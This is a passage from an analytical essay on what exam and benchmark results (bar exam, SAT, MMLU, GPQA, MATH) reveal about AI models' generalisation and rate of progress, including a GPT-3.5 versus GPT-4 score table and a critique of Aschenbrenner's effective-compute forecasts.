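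A cleverer machine might combine the answers to several similar questions. Mitchell lists this possibility, "approximate retrieval", among the reasons why benchmarks overstate ability. The objection is strong when the new questions closely resemble the old ones. The less similar they are, the more the machine has to adapt its stored answers, and at some point its method deserves to be called reasoning. Chollet also describes generalisation as a spectrum, from handling new examples of a familiar task to handling entirely new kinds of task. Results on new exam papers place the best models some way along this spectrum, though an exam's fixed syllabus and format limit how much generalisation it can test.

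### Choosing for a job neither has seen

Suppose a new ferry company has to choose between two machines to handle its refund claims, and neither machine has seen a refund claim before. One learned Go from the rules alone and became the best player in the world. The other passed thirty exams and has never played a game.

A company that needs to answer passengers' refund claims should choose a model that passes exams over a system that plays Go. The model can read the refund policy and write a reasonable reply immediately, while the Go system can't read. To use the Go system's learning method, someone would have to build a simulation of refund claims that scored every decision exactly, and let the system practise in it an enormous number of times. But if the job were adjusting the valves in a new type of chemical plant, and the company had a fast and accurate simulator, the Go system's method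 might well be the better choice.

The exam passer wins the first job because of what it already knows, including language and ordinary business customs, not because it has been shown to learn faster. To compare how well the two systems learn, the company would have to give both the same practice at an unfamiliar task and see which improved more. Passing many exams is therefore better evidence of how many kinds of task a system can attempt than winning one game is, though thirty exams may amount to only one to three independent results. Passing them is hardly better evidence of how well a system would learn a task unlike anything in its training.

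### Whether the exams show how fast models improve

A person who doubts that exams measure general ability might still use them to measure the speed of progress, but the result depends heavily on the unit. The table gives several measures of the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the bar exam.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, as OpenAI reported it | 10th | 90th | 80 points |
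| Percentile among first-time takers (Martínez) | 2nd | 62nd | 60 points |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 45.1% | 75.7% | 31 points |
| Share of answers known, corrected for guessing | 27% | 68% | 41 points |
| Total score, out of 400 | 213 | 298 | 85 points |

Progress measured in percentiles also looks faster on some exams than on others. *GPT 4 Exam Results*, which reproduces part of OpenAI's table, shows a rise between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from about the 87th to the 93rd percentile on SAT reading and writing, and from the 70th to the 89th on SAT math. The two models were 80 percentile points apart on the bar exam. The gap was much smaller on SAT reading and writing, mainly because GPT-3.5 already outscored most students there.

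Accuracy has a similar problem, because it depends on where a test's difficulty lies. On MMLU, GPT-4o gained only one point over GPT-4 in 14 months, which looks like a standstill. On GPQA Diamond, where scores were still low, the best score rose by about 45 points in 18 months. Aschenbrenner cites MATH, a set of school competition problems. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them in 2021, and the best models solved 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad 90%. That is a remarkable pace, but it also covers the middle of the scale, where scores usually rise fastest.

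Progress slowed sharply in the two years after GPT-4 if measured by training compute, but not if measured by GPQA scores. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but most of the leading models of those two years used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner tried to avoid this problem by counting "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in hardware by the improvement in algorithms. He estimated that hardware and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, and expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. Those trends alone would produce 10,000-fold growth in that time, so his forecast requires them to speed up. Improvements in algorithms are hard to measure except by their effect on test scores, so effective compute is not fully independent of the exams.

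His forecasts have a mixed record so far. In June 2024 he expected models to beat GPQA within a generation or two, and o1 outscored the specialists that September. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades his major predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. These results don't test whether the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was like growing from a preschooler into a high-school student, and a forecast of another step of the same size depends on that comparison being roughly right.

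The time models take to get from one human score to another is a more useful measure, because it doesn't depend on the units of the scale. On GPQA, models went from matching skilled outsiders to beating specialists in less than a year. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beating every human player. The comparison is loose, because going from outsider to specialist is a smaller step than going from beginner to world champion, and AI companies now spend far more than chess programmers ever did. But the gap in time is so large that progress on GPQA doesn't look slow even after allowing for both differences.
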